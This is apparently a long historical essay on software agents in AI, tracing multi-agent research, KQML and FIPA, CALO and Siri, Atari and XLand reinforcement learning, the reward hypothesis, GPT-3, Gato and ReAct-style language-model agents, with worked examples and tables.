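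These objections concern how to build one intelligent system, but an agent built as a unit may still have to deal with others. A Quakebot has enemies, and Nilsson's receptionists and counsellors would spend most of their time with people. Hutter's theory treats other agents as part of the environment, which works as long as they are computable, as all ordinary software is. But AIXI is not computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI is outside the set that the first one considers. Hutter's results therefore do not show that two such agents would learn to predict each other. This is a theoretical version of the difficulty that Alonso later described with two learning drivers on a narrow road.

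## Why few of the promised agents appeared (1996 to 2020)

Some researchers doubted the promises made for software agents well before Alonso wrote his essay. In his 1996 survey of the field, Hyacinth Nwana warned that "agent" had become a buzzword. He feared that agent research would repeat the history of AI, in which results fell short of ambitious claims and funding dried up. He advised serious researchers not to oversell their work and to stop calling their agents "intelligent".

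In 1997 Frederick Hayes-Roth, head of the expert-systems company Teknowledge, suggested that results might fall short because programs from different AI projects were hard to combine. He thought AI had succeeded more often than people believed. Businesses used thousands of expert systems, and the US Defense Department judged that one program, which helped plan air missions in the Gulf War, had more than repaid everything the department had ever spent on AI. But nearly all the successes were small, custom-built systems with one purpose in a stable setting. Each project had adapted its program to its own surroundings, so programmers could not easily make a vision program from one project work with a speech program from another.

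That adaptation took most of the work. A scheduling program has to suit an organisation's staff, databases and computers, and the way the organisation uses its schedules. In one company a schedule is a contract, and in another it controls production, so the same reasoning needs very different software around it. Hayes-Roth concluded that the more useful a system was, the less general it tended to be.

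Hayes-Roth asked for knowledge and components that developers could reuse, and for systems that did several tasks. He knew of no system that used the same knowledge for more than one function. This resembles Nilsson's complaint about performance programs, but Hayes-Roth was more concerned with cost. Building one application did little to make the next one cheaper, and a field that works this way will not reach general competence by building more applications. In 2002 Alonso still listed reusability among the areas that needed work.

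### Checking the promises in 1999

Three years after his survey, Nwana and a colleague at British Telecom's laboratories compared the promises of agent research with its results. Nwana and Ndumu, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, took as their main example a personal travel agent. It would arrange a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast by negotiating with the software of airlines, hotels and railways. They found that it would have to do six things:

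| Task | State of the work in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Find the services it needs | People kept the directories up to date by hand |
| Exchange messages with them | Proposed standards existed but were vague |
| Share definitions of terms such as "fare" | Researchers had largely ignored the problem |
| Use companies' old databases | Programmers mostly wrote a translating program for each one |
| Plan and coordinate the trip | Good methods existed, many from before 1994 |
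| Watch for strikes and delays | Each application needed its own solution |

Researchers had done best at planning and coordination, where they could borrow from established AI, and they kept publishing on those topics instead of the other problems. But the travel agent has to handle all six problems. If it handled each one successfully 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of its trips. Perfect planning would raise this only to 33 per cent.

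Nwana and Ndumu found hardly any multi-agent systems in use. They also checked three other promises:

- **Personal agents:** Maes had proposed agents that watch people work and learn to help them. Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers had quietly replaced this with a weaker aim, recommending films or books from a profile of the user. An agent that learns a simple task saves little effort, and one that helps with a complicated task needs a deep understanding of both the task and the user.
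- **Information agents:** a useful one might compile a report on six competitors' financial results while spending no more than £400 on access fees. Virtually no system could do this, and the best work was arguably still Etzioni and Weld's softbot of 1994.
- **Mobile agents:** developers had built hundreds of experimental systems, but no clear application that needed them.

A more modest travel agent did reach real users. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) describes the Travel Elves, programs that monitored people's trips. DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, used them in its offices. Things "did not go exactly as planned" there, and the problems led the team to new research.

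### A message between two agents

In the early 1990s a DARPA-sponsored group had begun work on the second task in the table, exchanging messages. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, drafted a standard format for messages between agents, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *The KQML Language* gives the example of a request for the price of IBM shares, which looks like this with its parts in a slightly different order:

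```
(ask-one
  :receiver stock-server
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology NYSE-TICKS
  :content  (PRICE IBM ?price))
```

The first word, *ask-one*, is the performative, which specifies the type of act, here a request for one answer. Performatives come from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats asking, telling and promising as actions. The next two parts identify the program that should receive the message and the language of its content. The ontology, NYSE-TICKS, is the set of definitions that both programs are supposed to share. The content has a blank, *?price*, which the server would fill in by replying with a *tell* message containing the price.

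The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, developed a similar language, and its message format became a standard in December 2002 (FIPA 2002). An earlier version listed thirteen parts of a message, including the protocol that a conversation follows and a deadline for replying.

Nwana and Ndumu took part in FIPA's work but doubted that it would succeed. They found its language ambiguous and could not tell when to use many of its performatives. They needed only a few for their own demonstrations. FIPA also defined performatives in a formal logic of belief and intention, which the average programmer would not know. For example, an agent should *inform* another of something only if it believes that thing is true, but one company has no practical way to check what another company's program believes. Nwana and Ndumu wondered how anyone would test whether an agent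 followed the standard.

### Why shared ontologies did not spread

Even a perfect message format would not have solved the harder problem of what the content means. In the request for IBM's share price, PRICE could mean the price of the last sale or the lowest price at which somebody is now offering to sell. It could be current or twenty minutes old. The message names an ontology that should settle such questions, but someone has to write the ontology, and both programs have to follow it.

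In principle, a shared ontology saves a great deal of work. If 200 travel companies each use their own terms, connecting every pair requires 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 translators. With a shared ontology, each company needs only one translator between its own terms and the shared ones, or 200 in total. But the first company to adopt the ontology gains nothing, because nobody else uses it yet, and the second can exchange data with only one other company. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the rest, and website owners had the same reason to put off joining the Semantic Web.

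Reusing an ontology for a different purpose could also be technically difficult, because the right definitions depend on the task. Nwana and Ndumu give the example of "first leg", which in travel means the first stage of a journey. An agent can interpret it that way only if it has already recognised that the request is about a trip. They thought researchers might have to settle for small ontologies, each for a limited task. These would help a travel program exchange data with an airline but would do little for an agent facing tasks its designers had not foreseen.

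Companies that wanted to exchange data usually chose the simpler method of publishing an application programming interface (API), a list of requests that their computers would accept, with instructions for programmers. A programmer read the instructions, worked out what "price" meant, and wrote code for that one service. As with earlier software, only the programmer knew what the terms meant.

Virginia and Frank Dignum, who had worked on agents for more than 25 years, reported in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (2020) that research on agent languages had "totally disappeared". Today's agents use newer protocols. The Dignums also found that work on open systems, in which independently designed agents decide for themselves whether to join, had never gone beyond proofs of concept. In most cases, developers designed all the agents from scratch to behave as the system required, so an outsider's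 agent could not simply join.

### Reasons to keep agents out

Some obstacles had more to do with money. Nwana and Ndumu pointed out that the travel agent needs information from many owners, all of whom want to profit from it. A shop that earns part of its income from advertising and extra purchases may lose that income if an agent reads only the price, and easy comparison also forces prices down. In 2000 a US court ordered Bidder's Edge, a company that gathered listings from many auction sites, to stop sending its programs to eBay without permission. The programs could already read eBay's pages, so better ontologies would not have helped.

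Website owners could hinder agents without blocking them, just by changing a page's layout. Web pages mixed information with instructions for displaying it, so a program looking for prices had to learn where they appeared on each page, and learn again whenever the layout changed. Owners who earned nothing from agents had no reason to keep their pages stable for them.

It was also unclear who would pay for an agent. In 1999 most of the young companies selling personal and information agents were losing money, and many of their products did little more than query several search engines at once. The companies earned revenue mostly by adding something to another company's service. Nwana and Ndumu wondered whether there was any core agent product to sell. They noted that a founder might still be bought out, as had happened with Firefly and Jango, which came from Etzioni and Weld's work.

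Commercial causes did much to hold back simple agents, but the technical causes are more relevant to general competence. If every site had opened its data to any program in a clear format, comparing prices would have been easy, so the main obstacle there was commercial. The travel agent, however, would still have had to read a news report about a strike, judge whether it affected the trip, and find another way to travel, and no programmer knew how to write down enough knowledge for that.

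### Where were the agents in 2007?

James Hendler, a co-author of the Semantic Web proposal, raised the question as editor of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) observed that there had been much research and talk but "few real-world implementations". The magazine printed readers' answers in its next issue. In *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, McBurney and Luck (2007) argued that agent technologies were "pervasive, not missing".

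The blogger Seth Ladd agreed with Hendler. In *I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, Ladd (2007) defined an agent as a program that seeks out data to satisfy a set of rules, reasons about the world, and acts towards its goals over a long period without direct human control. He could not see any programs that met this definition.

How many of the promised agents appeared depends heavily on the definition of "agent". For example, someone might set a program to bid for them in an online auction, with a limit of $80. When a rival bids $50, the program bids $51, and it continues until it wins or reaches the limit. It acts without approval at each step, responds to events, pursues a goal and deals with other bidders, so it arguably meets Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency. It fails Ladd's test because it does not reason about the world, and would keep bidding even if the seller's description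 made it obvious that the item was broken.

If such programs count, agents were common by 2007, and McBurney and Luck were right. This would also support part of Alonso's argument, that new networks would create demand for software that acts on its own. But much of this software did not need the broad competence that Alonso expected it to require. Hendler's question mattered more for AI's original goal, because the missing agents were the ones that would have needed to understand unfamiliar requests.

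### CALO, an assistant that was supposed to learn

The most expensive attempt to build an agent of this type had begun in 2003, when DARPA started a programme to develop assistants for military commanders and their staff. DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* describes existing software as brittle because people had to program it for every contingency. The new systems were to reason, learn from experience, explain what they were doing and cope with surprises. DARPA hoped they would allow much smaller command centres, since hundreds of staff then supported a few decision-makers. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, it was a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Hayes-Roth had argued that only a government could support long projects of this size.

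SRI International, a research institute in California, led the programme's main project, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO). Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) quotes CALO's principal investigator, Bill Mark, on the "enormous burden" of giving such a system all the knowledge it needs. He thought the knowledge would never stay current unless the system could learn. DARPA made CALO an office assistant because the researchers came from about 20 universities and all knew how offices worked.

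CALO had to learn "in the wild", which Robinson, in *Virtual Assistant Era Looms*, explains as learning through exposure to its environment without help from programmers. One part of it, PTIME, arranged meetings. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, describes how it worked:

1. The user typed a request, such as a meeting with Nigel and Kim next Tuesday afternoon.
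2. PTIME turned the request into soft constraints, which it could relax if no schedule satisfied them all.
3. It searched for possible schedules, including some that moved existing meetings, and typically displayed ten. Some were close to the user's known preferences, and others added variety.
4. The user chose one, and PTIME adjusted its model of the user's preferences.

For example, if the user chose to meet at four o'clock rather than at two, which would have required moving another meeting, PTIME could give more weight to leaving existing meetings alone. It learned from ordinary use, as Maes had wanted, but people had decided in advance what a meeting was and which of its features could matter.

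The complete assistant did much more. According to a history of Siri that HuffPost published in January 2013, if someone dropped out of a meeting, CALO could use what it had recorded about that person's role to decide whether to cancel, then find another time, send new invitations and book a room. It also collected documents for meetings and transcribed the discussions. HuffPost credits the project with reuniting branches of AI that had long worked apart. Alonso and Langley had both wanted complete systems to do this.

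### How the researchers tested it

Evaluators tested CALO each year on what it had learned. Yorke-Smith, who worked on PTIME, reports that the experiments measured how much learning improved CALO's performance in a controlled setting that imitated a period of real use. He and his colleagues later thought that too little of the evaluation had dealt with whether the technology was useful and easy to use.

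An assistant can learn without saving its owner time. Suppose the first suggestion from a meeting-scheduling assistant is right 40 per cent of the time at the start of the year and 60 per cent at the end. The assistant has clearly learned, but its owner still has to check every suggestion and may find it quicker to arrange the meeting alone.

Testing in real offices would have answered this question better, but it required software finished enough for people to adopt, which added considerably to the cost. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*, the longer article on PTIME that Yorke-Smith summarises, describes the difficulty of collecting adequate data without a working system in use. A learning assistant needs daily users in order to learn, but people will not use it every day until it has learned enough to help them. CALO was still too rough for ordinary office computers, so its annual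 exams are weak evidence that it could have replaced an assistant or a command staff.

### From CALO to Siri

CALO's best-known descendant, Siri, was less ambitious. While CALO was running, Mark and his colleague Norman Winarsky studied why people bought so few data services for their mobile phones, and concluded that the services were too hard to use. They applied the idea of an office assistant to this problem, and in 2007 SRI created Siri as a company. Xconomy reports that Siri licensed only a small part of the technology CALO had produced.

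Siri appeared as an iPhone app in February 2010. It interpreted requests using a model in which a restaurant had an address, a type of food, a rating and a price range, and "thriller" was a kind of film. A request to see a thriller therefore led to a search for films. The app connected to 42 web services through APIs, and could combine eight of them to suggest a romantic Italian restaurant near the user's office. It could also reserve a table, buy tickets or call a taxi, and the company earned a commission on purchases.

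Siri was closer to the promised agents than almost anything people could buy before it. It succeeded by avoiding the problem of an open network. Its developers chose the services, and people wrote the connections and the model of restaurants and films. The founders planned to add CALO's learning abilities later.

Apple bought the company in April 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011, after disconnecting it from most of the outside services. iPhone users could not book restaurants through Siri again until 2012. HuffPost's industry sources blamed Apple's size, since an agreement with such a powerful company needed many lawyers and meetings, while a start-up could make one quite easily. Apple also had to adapt Siri to dozens of languages, and seemed to prefer an assistant decent for many people to one excellent for a few.

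The lost abilities are unusually clear evidence of commercial causes, because the technology for them had already worked. But there were still technical limits too. In a December 2012 test, the investment bank Piper Jaffray found that Siri understood 91 per cent of queries but answered only 77 per cent correctly.

### Dignum and Dignum's verdict

In 2020, Dignum and Dignum judged that agents had not delivered on their promise in e-commerce, web services, serious games (games made for purposes such as training) or social simulation. People outside the field had accepted the concept of an agent, but there were very few real applications, and work on agent programming languages and design methods was declining.

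They gave two main causes. The first was that outsiders had no agent platform they could readily use. Several BDI languages were reasonably mature, but programs for real problems became convoluted because it was often easier to write a procedure than to have the agent plan. By contrast, anyone could download deep learning software, which trains many-layered neural networks, and quickly apply it to a problem.

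This seems to explain only a small part of the failure. A better platform would have made agents easier to program, but somebody would still have needed to supply their plans and their knowledge of the subject. Deep learning was attractive partly because it took over some of that work by learning from examples what programmers could not write down.

The second cause was that agent designs left out essential features of the problems. Video game characters need goals, quick reactions and consistent behaviour, which made them look like an ideal use for agents, but the standard platforms had no support for steering a body through a virtual world. BDI deliberation is poorly suited to steering, and the hybrid robots of the 1990s had used a separate fast layer for it. Dignum and Dignum also objected to the assumption that agents choose rationally in their own interests. People often act from habit,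 social convention or a split-second decision, so an agent that has to simulate or work with them must model more than rational choice.

### Their case that AI still needed agents

Dignum and Dignum nevertheless thought that AI needed agents more than ever. Machine learning was very good at turning an input into an output, such as a patient's symptoms into a diagnosis. They argued that most problems that call for intelligence are different, and gave the example of an 87-year-old with heart problems who has to decide whether to begin chemotherapy for bone cancer. Treatment might add a year of life, but the patient might be too ill to see family for most of it. The patient's partner may want to try everything, while the patient feels it is time to die.

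No label in a medical database gives the right answer. A system would have to talk with both people, find out what matters to them, and allow for preferences that change during the conversation. Dignum and Dignum thought pattern matching could not do this, because there are few records of such decisions and people's attitudes vary enormously. They proposed an agent that recognises the social situation and normally follows the standard behaviour for it. If the situation is unfamiliar, the agent deliberates from its values and goals, and it learns from how well each action works.

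The example is a good argument that some problems need interaction, but a weaker one for the particular design, which was an untested sketch. The point about scarce data also assumes that a system has to learn about such decisions from records of similar ones, but people advise each other on cases they have never met, using knowledge gained elsewhere.

### The agent idea or the knowledge inside it

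Much of this history is evidence against relying on knowledge that people wrote by hand. It was expensive, suited one task at a time, and went out of date. Hayes-Roth found that developers could not move it between systems, and Mark made learning central to CALO because entering knowledge by hand was a burden. Reliance on such knowledge also stopped the travel agent from reading about a strike, and limited Siri to subjects its developers had modelled.

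Hand-written knowledge was only one of the problems. Maes's agents learned from their users but did only simple tasks, because they learned little beyond what those users did repeatedly. CALO also learned, but after five years it was not ready for ordinary offices. Mobile agents mostly lacked a purpose. A shop that does not want agents can also turn them away, however intelligent they are.

The failures are much stronger evidence against the belief that a demanding environment would lead researchers to general competence than against the agent idea itself. Flexible agents had been needed on the internet since the early 1990s, but for most of the next quarter of a century companies built narrow programs or left the difficult parts to people. Nothing in the failures shows that a system should not observe its surroundings, choose an action and check the result, and Siri's users evidently wanted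 software that would do things for them.

A fair test of the agent idea would have kept the loop of observing and acting but replaced the hand-written knowledge with much broader knowledge. Researchers could not run that test in 1999 or 2007, because no program had the knowledge to recognise a strike, explain why it might stop a train, and suggest what a traveller could do instead.

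## General competence from trained networks (2013 to 2022)

Between 2013 and 2022, researchers found two ways to produce broad abilities without writing the knowledge by hand. Both used neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values called weights. Some networks learned by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, which fit Alonso's emphasis on learning. Others learned only to predict text, and these acquired broad knowledge first.

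### Learning Atari games from the score

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from the London company DeepMind, described a network that learned to play old video games from the picture on the screen. It was given no description of objects such as balls or enemies. The network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The reward was the change in the game's score, and for each joystick action the network estimated the total future reward if the agent took that action and then played as well as possible. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chose one at random to discover new possibilities.

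After each action, the program compared the estimate with a better-informed one:

target = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the network's estimate for taking action *a′* in the new situation *s′*. "Max" means the highest of these estimates across the possible actions.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0 and of moving right at 2.2. The agent tries left, breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network then estimates the value of the best next action at 1.5. If *γ* is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so the program adjusts the weights to move the estimate for left toward 2.35. Once that estimate passes the one for right, the agent's policy changes and it will normally go left.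 It will also tend to go left in situations that look similar, because the same weights produce all the estimates. Samuel's checkers program had corrected its early estimates with later ones in much the same way.

The table gives average scores for the agent and for random play, and the median score of an expert human after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | Agent | Human |
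|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results in the last three games to the need for strategies that extend over a long time.

They used the same design and settings for all seven games, with one exception. In Space Invaders the agent had to look at the screen slightly more often, because at the usual interval it could not see the blinking lasers. The learning method was therefore general, but each game needed its own trained network, and one trained on Pong could not play Breakout. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes separate weights for each task as the common practice in this type of research. According to *Learning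 to Play* (2026), a 2020 system succeeded at 57 Atari games using a controller that managed how it learned each one.

### XLand

In 2021 DeepMind tried to train one network to play a huge number of games. It wanted agents that could "react to completely new conditions", and it wanted to train them without any data from human players (DeepMind, 2021). *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the environment, XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them.

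An XLand goal consists of simple facts about the world, similar to the facts in a STRIPS planner. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is true, and a game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes. Joining such facts with "and", "or" and "not" gives more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The network received its goal as an input along with the view in front of it, so the same weights could be used for any of these games.

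An agent learns nothing from many randomly generated games, because it either never scores or scores whatever it does. The training program therefore tested each proposed game and kept it only if the agent did clearly better than random play but had not yet mastered it, so the games became harder as the agent improved. When the team removed only this selection step, the agent's measured performance on its weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent.

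The team tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held out of training. The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, a low standard because one point out of 900 was enough. The other tasks were impossible even for people. The team also used a selection of unseen tasks that it had designed by hand. An agent trained from scratch on one of these tasks for 30 minutes reached, on average, about 9 per cent of the 900-point maximum. The XLand agent reached 39 per cent without practice and 77 per cent after 30 minutes of it. Its skills had clearly transferred, whereas RoboCup teams had failed to cope even with changes that should have helped them.

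Part of what transferred was a tendency to try things out. In one task, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up. But it failed at tasks that required several ramps, and it fell into chasms and got stuck, because every place in its training worlds had a way out.

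Alonso had wanted agents to perform well in environments their designers did not have in mind, and XLand met this standard only in part. The designers did not foresee the individual games, but they supplied the physics, the objects and the facts that made up every goal, so nobody could state a goal such as booking a bus. NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports the harsher view of the games researcher Julian Togelius that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. It also reports that DeepMind used its language model Gemini for a later game agent, SIMA 2.

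### Is reward enough?

Also in 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward Is Enough" that learning from reward could lead to artificial general intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes their hypothesis that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve a single end, earning as much reward as possible. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts their example of a squirrel hiding nuts. Even if the squirrel's only aim is to avoid hunger, it has to recognise nuts, carry them, remember where it put them and deal with other squirrels. If a simple goal in a rich environment demands so many abilities, an agent that gets good enough at earning the reward will have acquired them.

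This argument adds a learning method to Alonso's claim that demanding environments require general agents, but it leaves open how much experience the method needs. The Atari agent trained on 10 million frames per game, which is at least 46 hours of play at normal speed, while the human expert had about two hours. The expert also started with a lifetime of other experience, and a squirrel starts with whatever abilities its species has evolved. An agent can learn only what its environment contains, so one trained only in XLand will learn nothing about railways.

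Critics mostly objected to expressing all of an agent's goals as a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that natural intelligence has to balance conflicting objectives. A delivery robot, for instance, should be both fast and safe. With a single reward, someone has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable to save a minute. If the robot kept separate scores for speed and safety, it could change the balance when it entered a school. The paper adds that even if a single reward did produce general intelligence, using one would make harmful outcomes much more likely.

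*Reward is not enough* (2022) cites a finding that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose a receptionist may greet visitors in English or French but must use the same language all day. Let English earn *e*₁ in the morning and *e*₂ in the afternoon, and let French earn *f*₁ and *f*₂. The two acceptable days earn *e*₁ + *e*₂ and *f*₁ + *f*₂, and the two unacceptable days earn *e*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ + *e*₂. Each pair has the same total, so the acceptable days cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. A designer who notices the problem can solve it by including the morning's language in the afternoon's situation. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling (2022) worked out the conditions under which Sutton's older claim that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards is true.

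These are good objections to the hypothesis as a complete theory of intelligence. But a result from 2020 mattered more to the history of agents, because it showed broad abilities in a network that had never been trained with rewards for acting.

### Learning by predicting text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text taken mostly from the web, with some books and Wikipedia.

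Suppose a text contains the words "The drivers went on strike, so the train was cancelled". When the network has received everything up to "was", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "cancelled" a probability of 0.1, its error is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The training program then changes all the weights slightly to make "cancelled" more likely after such words. If the probability rises to 0.4, the error falls to 0.92. For a whole text, the error is

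*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability the network gave it after receiving all the earlier tokens.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text to predict the next token. Nobody wrote a rule about strikes, but a network cannot predict sentences about rail strikes well unless its weights somehow connect strikes with trains. The same applies to sums, translations and the endings of stories. The training objective was narrow, but the text covered almost every subject people write about.

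The Atari agent's actions determined which pictures it received next. During training, GPT-3's predictions did not affect the text it received, because the next token was always the one a human author had written. GPT-3 had no environment to act on and no goals of its own.

### Tasks from a few examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples of each new task. GPT-3 could often do a task after receiving a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. For example, a prompt might contain:

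```
t!r/a.i n = train
h.o/t!e l = hotel
t/i.c!k e.t =
```

The most likely continuation is "ticket", so GPT-3 does the task by predicting the text, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured how much the examples helped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
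| Remove symbols inserted in a word | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Restore a word after rotating its letters | 4 | 22 | 38 |
| Answer trivia questions | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Recover a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples did little to improve GPT-3's answers to trivia questions, which had to come from knowledge it already had. They helped much more with the first two word puzzles, which are unlikely to be common in ordinary text. Brown and colleagues could not generally tell whether GPT-3 was learning a task from the prompt or recognising one from its training, but they thought the puzzles were especially likely to be new to it. GPT-3 could also use invented words. Given the definition of a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote a sensible sentence about a father driving one to work.

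With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly, 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about 25 per cent of four-digit ones. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in its training text in the forms the researchers searched for, so it was not simply recalling the answers. But its accuracy fell too sharply with each extra digit for it to have had a reliable method for addition. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge.

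Specially trained programs still beat GPT-3 at many tasks, but it could attempt dozens that nobody had designed it for, and people could specify a new one in ordinary language. In this respect it was closer to general competence than any of the agents built for spacecraft, football or trading. It was also a little like Nilsson's educable system, except that it kept nothing it learned from one prompt to the next. A prompt could hold at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words.

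### Gato, an agent trained by prediction

Reed and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022 with Gato, another DeepMind system. They converted text, images, button presses and the movements of robot joints into sequences of tokens, and trained one network on all of them. Like GPT-3, Gato learned to predict the next token, but some of its tokens represented actions. To play a game, it received the current picture, predicted the action an expert would take, performed that action and received the next picture.

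Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights, covered 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It learned to act from records of other agents' behaviour, most of which came from specialists trained by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the expert's score in more than 450 simulated tasks, and matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 games, so generality reduced Atari performance at this size.

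Gato's earlier training helped it learn some new tasks but not others. All its earlier robot data showed a red block being placed on a blue one. After further training that included 500 human demonstrations of placing a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained only on the new task. For the Atari game Boxing, earlier training on other tasks gave no benefit, and a smaller version of Gato seemed to do better without it. Gato also could not learn a new game from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 learned word puzzles, because a useful demonstration was too long to fit. For most of its control tasks, someone had to define a reward and train a specialist agent before Gato could learn them.

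### What this meant for the 2002 argument

Alonso had argued that building agents would bring AI closer to general competence, which implies that agents would come first. GPT-3 is strong evidence against that order, because general competence came first from a system that was not an agent in his sense. It did not act on an environment or pursue goals there, and nobody had built it to cope with the internet. GPT-3 also weakens Nilsson's complaint that building tools for precise, specialised tasks had not moved AI towards its original goal. Predicting the next word is such a task, yet work on it produced more general competence than decades of work on agents.

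A defender of agents can reply that GPT-3's training text came from people who had interacted with the world. Travellers wrote about strikes because strikes had left them stranded, and cooks wrote recipes after trying them. On this view, GPT-3 learned from interaction secondhand, as Gato learned from the specialists' records. This seems right, and it may explain some of GPT-3's gaps, since few people bother to write that cheese does not melt in a fridge. But it supports only the claim that interaction is a source of knowledge. Alonso advised researchers to build agents, and they could get much of this knowledge without doing so.

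The better reply is that knowing about many tasks is different from completing them. GPT-3 could suggest a bus during a rail strike, but on its own it could not check the timetable, buy the ticket or notice that the bus was full. Small errors also add up over the steps of a task, as they would have for the travel agent researchers imagined in 1999. An agent that can check its results has a chance to correct them. Brown and colleagues themselves suggested that useful virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions", and proposed reinforcement learning as one way to go beyond prediction.

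## Agents built on language models (2022 to December 2026)

GPT-3 could write about a task but could not carry it out. In 2022 researchers began to let language models act by treating some of the models' text as commands. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

### The loop

Most of these agents follow a pattern that Yao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct*. Their prompt contained worked examples in which short passages of reasoning alternated with actions and results, and the model worked through a new task in the same format. An ordinary program checked the model's output for text in the form of an action, carried out any action it found, added the result to the prompt and ran the model again.

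Suppose a traveller in Leeds wants to reach York by noon on Monday for at most £40. The context, meaning all the text the model receives, begins with this goal and a description of each available tool. A run might then go like this:

| Reasoning | Action | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| The train is the usual way to York | find_trains(Leeds, York, Monday) | No trains because of a strike |
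| A strike on the railway does not stop buses | find_buses(Leeds, York, Monday) | 08:10, £9, full; 09:40, £12, six seats |
| The 09:40 arrives before noon and costs less than £40 | book_bus(09:40) | Payment refused, card expired |
| Only the traveller can supply another card | ask_user(new card) | New card details |
| The seats may have gone in the meantime | find_buses(Leeds, York, Monday) | 09:40, £12, two seats |

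The result of each action is added to the text from which the model predicts its next words, so if a result reports a rail strike, the model is likely to search for buses next. The model's weights do not change during the run, just as they did not change when GPT-3 learned to solve a word puzzle from examples in its prompt.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on a simulated household and a simulated online shop. With only one or two examples in the prompt, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher in the household and 10 points higher in the shop than that of earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. On questions that required facts from Wikipedia, it did slightly worse than the same model reasoning without tools (27.4 against 29.4 per cent correct). In a sample of wrong answers, however, invented facts caused 56 per cent of the failures without tools and none of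 ReAct's. ReAct failed more often because of bad reasoning, such as repeating the same steps, or searches that found nothing useful.

Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Without any checks, the agent completes the task 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If it detects 80 per cent of its errors and retries those steps once, each step's failure rate falls from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and the agent completes the task 79 per cent of the time.

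### A general program that uses tools

A language model that uses tools is close to Nilsson's picture of a general program that uses specialised ones as people do. The model selects a suitable tool, puts the problem into the tool's format, reads the answer and acts on it. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can often start using a new tool as soon as its prompt describes the tool. Etzioni and Weld had to describe each internet service to their softbot in logic, but a language model can use the instructions that programmers write for each other.

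The loop also resembles a BDI agent's. Botti thinks the real advance is that a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, whereas a BDI agent can use only the plans in its library.

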